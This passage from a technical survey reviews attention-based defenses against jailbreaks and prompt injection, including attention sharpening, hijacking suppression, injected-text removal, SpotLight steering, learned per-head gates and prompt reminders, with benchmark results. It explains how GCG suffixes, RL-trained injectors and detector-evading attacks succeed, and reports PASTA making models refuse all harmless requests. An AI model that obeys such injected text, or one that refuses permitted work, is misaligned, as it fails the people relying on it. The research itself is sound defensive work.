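The reward might also help by making the search easier. Pandya and colleagues found that, against SecAlign, the signal GCG normally uses to choose promising changes hardly improved on an unguided search, so almost any better signal might have raised the success rate. A useful control would reward attention to an unrelated part of the prompt, with everything else the same. If that helped as much, attention to the attacker's text would have no special role. This control would still not separate the effect of the attacker's text gaining attention from the effect of the instruction losing it.

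Across these experiments, the gain from rewarding attention ranges from 1 point to more than 40, partly because plain GCG already worked better in some cases than in others. Attention may also matter more in some models, or the rewards may fit some models better. The published results aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

### Testing a defense

The SecAlign results are a reason not to approve a defense solely because an attack that ignores attention failed against it. Such an attack can fail because the model is robust or because its search missed text that would have worked, so its failure is weak evidence that the model would resist an attack that uses attention. An evaluator with white-box access should run both kinds of attack under the same conditions and compare the results.

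Pandya and colleagues also recommend reporting attack success at several lengths of adversarial text and from several random starting points. A web page or an email has room for far more text than any of these tests allowed, so a success rate at one short length is a poor guide. They would call a defense strong if its failure rate rises only slightly as the attacker is allowed more text. By that standard, SecAlign did badly even against plain GCG, whose success rate on Mistral rose from 32.5% to 70% with 75% more text. Tests should also vary the injected task, because doing so changed Jia and colleagues' results so much.

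Researchers have also published tests in which the attacker knows that the system monitors attention. In one, by Jia and colleagues, Attention Tracker missed most of the attacks.

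## Changing attention during a model's run to resist attacks

Some defenses change how a model distributes its attention while it runs, or delete text so that the model can't attend to it. They aim to stop the attack and still answer the user, whereas a detector leaves the model's attention unchanged and rejects inputs that look suspicious.

If an attack succeeds by shifting attention, reversing the shift should make it fail. But as in the causal tests, the attack may fail only because the change disrupts the model, so evaluations need to check what the model writes instead and how well it still does ordinary tasks.

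### Sharpening attention over the prompt

After describing attention slipping, Hu and colleagues proposed a defense called attention sharpening. It divides the scores of the prompt's tokens by a temperature $T$ below 1 before the softmax. This widens the gaps between the scores, so tokens with high weights gain attention and tokens with low weights lose it:

$$\alpha'_i = A \cdot \frac{\exp(s_i / T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(s_j / T)}$$

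Here $s_i$ is the score of prompt token $i$, $n$ is the number of prompt tokens, and $A$ is the total attention that the head would normally give the prompt. Multiplying by $A$ keeps that total constant, so the answer tokens already written keep their usual share of attention.

The table below shows two invented cases with $T = 0.5$, which squares the weights and then rescales them. Each stretch of text counts as one token, and the prompt receives 0.80 of the attention in total.

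| Text | Request ahead: before | After | Context ahead: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Jailbreak context | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Template | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Sharpening returns attention to the request only if the request already has the higher weights. In a real prompt, sharpening acts on the weights of single tokens, so a request whose attention is spread over many tokens can lose attention even if its total is higher. Suppose a request has ten tokens with a weight of 0.03 each, and one suffix token has a weight of 0.20. If the combined weight of these eleven tokens stays at 0.50, sharpening can cut the request's total from 0.30 to 0.09 and raise the suffix token to 0.41.

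Hu and colleagues offer two explanations for why sharpening works, which correspond to the two cases in the table. If sharpening concentrates attention on the harmful request, the model recognizes the request and refuses. If it concentrates attention on the context, the model may overlook the request and write something that doesn't answer it. In the second case, the defense blocks harm without returning attention to the request, so it could work even if attention slipping didn't cause the jailbreak.

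One explanation predicts refusals and the other predicts irrelevant text, but the classifier that Hu and colleagues used counts both as failed attacks. Counting them separately and measuring the attention rate during sharpening would show which explanation is more often correct. The answer also matters for prompt injection, which they didn't test, because if an injected instruction already gets more attention than the original one, sharpening would give it even more.

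They tested sharpening on jailbreaks from GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and many-shot jailbreaking, using only prompts that had worked on the undefended model. They chose a temperature for each model to balance safety against the quality of ordinary answers. As before, the win rate is how often GPT-4 rated the model's answers above those of an older OpenAI model on the 805 instructions of the AlpacaEval test.

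| Model | Attacks that still worked | Win rate, no defense | Win rate, sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 28% | 87.1% | 84.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 86.8% | 84.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% | 79.1% | 76.0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 75% | 79.5% | 78.1% |
| Average | 51% | 83.2% | 80.7% |

Half of the attacks still worked on average, and three quarters did on Mistral. Token Highlighter did slightly better on both measures. The effect of sharpening may also be smaller than it appears in the table, because the models choose their words with some randomness and some of these prompts would probably fail on a second attempt even without a defense. Rerunning the prompts at $T = 1$ would show how many do.

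The main advantage of sharpening is that, by Hu and colleagues' calculation, it needs no more memory or passes through the model than running without a defense. SmoothLLM needs 20 times as many passes because it runs 20 altered copies of the prompt, and Token Highlighter needs about twice the memory. These figures don't include any slowdown from replacing a fast attention kernel with a program that can rescale the scores.

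Hu and colleagues also ran the GCG search against models with sharpening. The average success rate was 42% without sharpening, 34% at $T = 0.4$ and 23% at $T = 0.2$. About two thirds of that improvement comes from Qwen2.5, where the rate fell from 63% to 11%. On Llama 3.1 it fell only from 11% to 9%. Temperatures as low as 0.2 also made the models' answers worse, as measured by win rate.

### Shrinking the largest contributions

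The knockout tests in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* showed that GCG jailbreaks depend on the path from the suffix to the final template tokens. The defense in the same paper, called hijacking suppression, weakens that path in three steps:

1. List every contribution from a token in the user's message to a final template token, across all heads and layers.
2. Select the 1% with the highest attention weights.
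3. Multiply the selected contributions by 0.1 and leave the others unchanged.

In a model with 1,024 heads, a message of 40 tokens followed by five template tokens produces 204,800 contributions, and the defense shrinks 2,048 of them, or 1%. It works without identifying which part of the message is the suffix.

This doesn't transfer the lost attention to other text in the same layer, whereas changing the scores before the softmax does. In the earlier example of dominance scores, shrinking the suffix's contribution to a tenth would raise the request's dominance score from 0.32 to 0.75 but leave its attention weight at 0.2. The request becomes more influential because the suffix competes with it less.

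Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the defense on about 1,500 GCG prompts. They measured ordinary performance with AlpacaEval and with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | GCG success | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0% → 9.3% | 65.6% → 63.4% | 56.7% → 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0% → 16.3% | 35.2% → 34.2% | 57.5% → 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% → 23.7% | 54.3% → 52.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% |

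The losses are at most 1 point on MMLU and 2.2 points on AlpacaEval. Each AlpacaEval score has an error range of about ±1.5 points, so the true loss could be somewhat larger or close to zero. The success rates aren't directly comparable with those for sharpening, because Hu and colleagues used a wider mix of attacks and started from a success rate of 100%.

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested suppression only on GCG suffixes. They didn't try it on AutoDAN, PAIR, many-shot jailbreaks or prompt injections, or search for new suffixes with the defense on. Suppression may be less effective against plain-language jailbreaks, because the handwritten suffixes in their experiments dominated the template tokens much less than GCG suffixes did. If no suffix dominates, the top 1% could include contributions from the harmful request, and shrinking those might weaken a refusal. An attacker who knows the rule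 could try to spread the suffix's influence over more tokens so that more of it falls outside the top 1%.

### Finding and removing injected text

Deleting an injection prevents the model from attending to it at all. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Rennervate, a system that uses attention to decide which tokens to delete. The model starts its answer as usual, and Rennervate records how much attention each token of the outside data receives from up to 32 answer tokens in every head. In Llama 3 8B, that gives up to 32,768 attention weights per data token.

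A small neural network, with fewer than a million parameters, uses these weights to score each token and classify it as clean or injected. It learns which answer tokens and which heads to rely on. Rennervate then averages each token's score with those of its neighbors in a five-token window, which removes isolated errors. For example, if five tokens in a row scored 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the middle token's average would be 0.26, so it would count as clean. In the middle of a real injection, the neighbors would also have high scores, so the average would stay high.

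Rennervate reports an attack when it flags more than five tokens in a row as injected. It can also delete the flagged tokens so the model can do its original task with the cleaned text. An agent would have to wait for this check to finish before acting.

Zhong and colleagues trained the network on a dataset of 100,000 injected and 10,000 clean examples, after setting aside 5,000 of each for testing. Most of the injections were simple questions, such as what the first month of the year is. Across five models from 2023 and 2024, accuracy on the test set ranged from 97.9% to 99.6%, while Attention Tracker's accuracy was 83.2% on Llama 3 8B.

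The detector was more accurate when it used more answer tokens. On Dolly 7B, its accuracy was 80.9% with one token, 93.0% with two and 97.6% with eight. For this detector at least, the first few answer tokens together contain much more information than a single one.

The table below gives the attack success rates before and after removal, as ranges across models and datasets. Neural Exec also searches for injections automatically, and TAP is a version of PAIR that explores several lines of attack at once.

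| Test | Models | No defense | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected questions | Five | 61–86% | 0–0.2% |
| Five new pairs of tasks | Five | 7–98% | 0–24% |
| GCG and Neural Exec | Llama 2 7B | 83–100% | 0–7% |
| PAIR and TAP | Five | 94–100% | 0–19% |
| GCG that also tries to evade the detector | Llama 2 7B | 93–99.5% | 0–5% |

The last test is demanding because the attacker knows the detector and optimizes the injection so that every token looks clean. But Zhong and colleagues ran it only on Llama 2, where PAIR and TAP never succeeded. On Llama 3, PAIR succeeded in 19% of cases and TAP in 9%, so this optimized attack might succeed more often there too. The 24% result also comes from Llama 3, on a pair of tasks where the detector missed 35% of the injections.

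Removing most of an injection can stop the attack but still spoil the answer. When the original task was grammar correction and the injection contained a second task with its own material, the win rate against answers to clean text was only 2% to 17%, where 50% would mean no loss. Parts of the injected material stayed in the text. With only an injected instruction, the rate was still around 20%, because one wrongly labelled token is enough to ruin a grammar correction. False alarms can also spoil answers, because the system may delete genuine text. On one pair of new tasks, it flagged 21.5% of clean inputs on Falcon 7B.

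### Raising attention to the instruction

PASTA and InstABoost increase attention to an instruction without deleting anything. According to *The Safety Operator* (2026), PASTA multiplies the attention weights, while InstABoost adds a constant to the scores before the softmax. A third tool, SpotLight, adds more when the instruction is getting less attention.

Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, set a target share $\psi_{\text{target}}$ for the instruction. If a head gives it a smaller share, $\psi_{\text{current}}$, SpotLight adds this amount to each of the instruction's scores:

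$$b = \log\left(\frac{\psi_{\text{target}}}{\psi_{\text{current}}}\right)$$

Adding $b$ multiplies the instruction's unnormalized weight by the ratio of the two shares. The table below compares this with multiplying that weight by 5 in every head.

| Instruction's attention | With a constant factor of 5 | With SpotLight, target 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 0.093 | 0.093 |
| 0.050 | 0.208 | 0.095 |
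| 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.500 |

The constant factor leaves the last head with little attention for anything but the instruction. SpotLight does not change that head. In the other two, it raises attention to the instruction to slightly below the target, because raising one weight also enlarges the softmax denominator.

Venkateswaran and Contractor tested SpotLight on seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. One test used 2,000 harmful requests from WildJailbreak, with a system prompt that listed forbidden topics and told the model to reply "I cannot answer". Raising attention to these instructions increased refusals by 6.2% on average and exact use of the required reply by 9.7%, so some of the benefit came from closer adherence to the required wording rather than from more refusals.

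Too much attention to a safety instruction can make a model useless. Under PASTA, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B refused every harmless request in the same test. SpotLight slightly improved the average response to harmless requests, though two models did a little worse, and setting an extreme attention target made the output incoherent. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025), which introduced InstABoost, also reports that earlier attention methods can harm output by making the model focus too heavily on the instruction. InstABoost matched or beat those methods on a set of 15 tasks.

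These results show that more attention to a safety rule can improve compliance with it, but not how well steering would work against an attacker who optimizes the text to overcome it.

### A separate gate for each head

*Heads of Security*, from October 2026, is the most direct test of attention steering against adaptive prompt injections. The application marks each token as trusted, untrusted or part of the template. Tool outputs are normally untrusted, while the system prompt, the user's request and the model's own text are trusted. For each kind of text, each attention head learns a gate between 0 and 1 that multiplies the text's unnormalized attention weights.

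The table below applies gates to the grammar example from the start. The gate values come from an illustration in the paper, and the attention scores are the invented ones used earlier.

| Text | Gate | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 1 | 0.237 | 0.699 |
| Text to correct | 0.1 | 0.087 | 0.026 |
| Formatting marker | 0.9 | 0.032 | 0.085 |
| Injected instruction | 0.1 | 0.644 | 0.190 |

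This head now attends mainly to the original instruction, but it also attends less to the sentence it should help correct. The model can still do the task if other heads keep their gates open and attend to the data, which is why the method learns each gate separately instead of reducing attention to untrusted text everywhere.

Each head has nine gate values, one for each pairing of the kind of token that attends with the kind it attends to. Training changes only these values, of which Llama 3.3 70B has 46,080. Meta-SecAlign, the successor to SecAlign, adjusts 349 million parameters using the same training data and objective.

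They then attacked the models with RL-Hammer, which trains a second language model by trial and error to write successful injections. The table gives the success rate of the strongest attacker on InjecAgent tasks.

| Model | No defense | SecAlign training | Learned gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97% | 85% | 10% |

The attacker trained directly against the gates on gpt-oss-20b succeeded in 3% of cases, while the 10% success rate came from an attacker trained against SecAlign. The researchers suggest that the first attacker succeeded too rarely during training to learn much. The low rates may therefore be partly due to a training method that relies on early successes, and an attacker with a better starting point might do better.

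The gates were less effective against a white-box search that GPT-5.6 Sol developed over 50 rounds specifically to beat them on gpt-oss-20b. They didn't prevent the attack, but the search needed about three times as much computation to break half of the test cases as it did against the undefended model or SecAlign.

On Llama 3.3 70B, the gates reduced the success rate of fixed attacks on AgentDojo from 23.1% to 0.9%, and the share of tasks the model completed when it wasn't under attack rose from 53.7% to 58.5%. On AgentDyn, another agent benchmark, the gates lowered that share from 33.7% to 18.3%, while SecAlign raised it to 41.7%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with five worked examples in the prompt, the model with gates scored 54.8%, close to the original model's 56.3%, while SecAlign scored 16.1% because it often answered one of the examples instead of the question.

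The researchers acknowledge that some tasks require an agent to follow instructions in outside content, such as the steps for installing software. A strict boundary could block those steps, which may explain some of the loss on AgentDyn.

Most heads learned to attend less to untrusted text, but a minority learned to attend to it more. The researchers tested the two groups on gpt-oss-20b by switching off the gates in one group at a time. The model's task was to summarize emails and flag any injected instructions.

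| Active gates | Injections obeyed | Injections flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86% | 11.0% |
| Heads that turn away from untrusted text | 0.31% | 3.6% |
| Heads that turn towards it | 0.32% | 28.2% |
| All | 0.37% | 3.1% |

Attending more to the untrusted text helped the model detect injections without making it follow them more often. With all the gates active, the model flagged fewer injections than with no defense, so an operator who relies on it to report attacks would need a separate detector.

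### Adding a reminder to the prompt

A developer who can't change the model's attention directly can change the prompt instead. In June 2026, *"Important You should give me full credits!"* examined reminders that tell an automatic grader not to follow instructions in a student's answer. With a reminder in the prompt, Qwen3-4B again gave the grading rubric more attention than the injection, though the injection still got about as much attention as other parts of the answer.

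The researchers compared three reminders, again averaging attention over all heads.

| Reminder | Position | Attention to the reminder | Fall in attention to the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the student's text as data | Before the answer | 0.073 | 54.5% |
| Check for manipulation | After the answer | 0.071 | 28% |
| Final rule for grading | After the answer | 0.090 | 32% |

The first reminder reduced attention to the injection the most, although a different reminder drew the most attention. The researchers think the first reminder worked best because it set a boundary before the model read the student's text. The injection's tokens can indeed attend to a reminder only if it comes before them. But the three reminders also differ in wording, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position.

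Less attention to the injection also doesn't necessarily mean fewer successful attacks. In the main tests, an attack counted as successful if it raised the student's grade. Reminders reduced the success rate of handwritten attacks on Qwen3-4B to 23%, from an average of about 60% over the four datasets. Attacks that added many invented examples of generous grading still succeeded in 84% of cases, almost the same as without a reminder. Such examples can influence the grade without containing an order that the model could ignore.

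Reminders changed scores in normal grading by less than 1% on average. But PIGuard, a separate text classifier, protected Qwen3-4B better, reducing the two success rates to 4% and 17%. Those rates hold only if the grader can recover the correct grade for every answer PIGuard flags.

### Choosing between the methods

The table below compares what each method needs, the overhead it adds when the model runs, and the main weakness found so far.

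| Method | What it needs to know | Added cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention sharpening | A suitable temperature for each model | No extra passes | Can strengthen focus on the attacker's text |
| Hijacking suppression | Which tokens come from the user and which from the template | A change at the final template tokens | Tested only on GCG suffixes |
| Removing injected text | Which text is data, plus labelled injections for training | Starting the answer, then running the cleaned prompt | Can leave parts of the attack or delete genuine text |
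| SpotLight | Which text is the instruction, and a target share | A change in every head | Too high a target makes the output incoherent |
| Learned gates | Which text is trusted, plus training examples | Training once for each model | Lost almost half of completed tasks on AgentDyn |
| Reminder | Where the untrusted text begins and ends | A slightly longer prompt | Barely affected attacks that used invented examples |

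Defenders have an advantage against prompt injections that they lack against jailbreaks, because developers can usually tell which text came from a tool and have the application mark it as untrusted. In a jailbreak, the attacker writes both the harmful request and the context around it, and nothing marks where one ends and the other begins, so sharpening and suppression act on the whole message. Steering tools can still raise attention to a safety rule in the system prompt, since the developer knows where that rule is.

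The choice of method also depends on access to the model. Anyone can add a reminder to a closed model's prompt, but the other methods require control over the model or at least access to its attention weights. Text removal can partly avoid this requirement. Zhong and colleagues suggest running a small open model locally to clean the data before sending it to the closed one. The drawback, as with running Attention Tracker on a separate model, is that the attention comes from a model other than the protected one.

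Except for the evasion test on text removal, the adaptive attacks described here optimized only for the attacker's desired output or for success in getting it. Anyone who adopts one of these defenses should also test it with an attack optimized to increase the model's attention to the attacker's text. They should keep the defense on while optimizing the attack, because text optimized against the original model may not exploit weaknesses that the change in attention creates.
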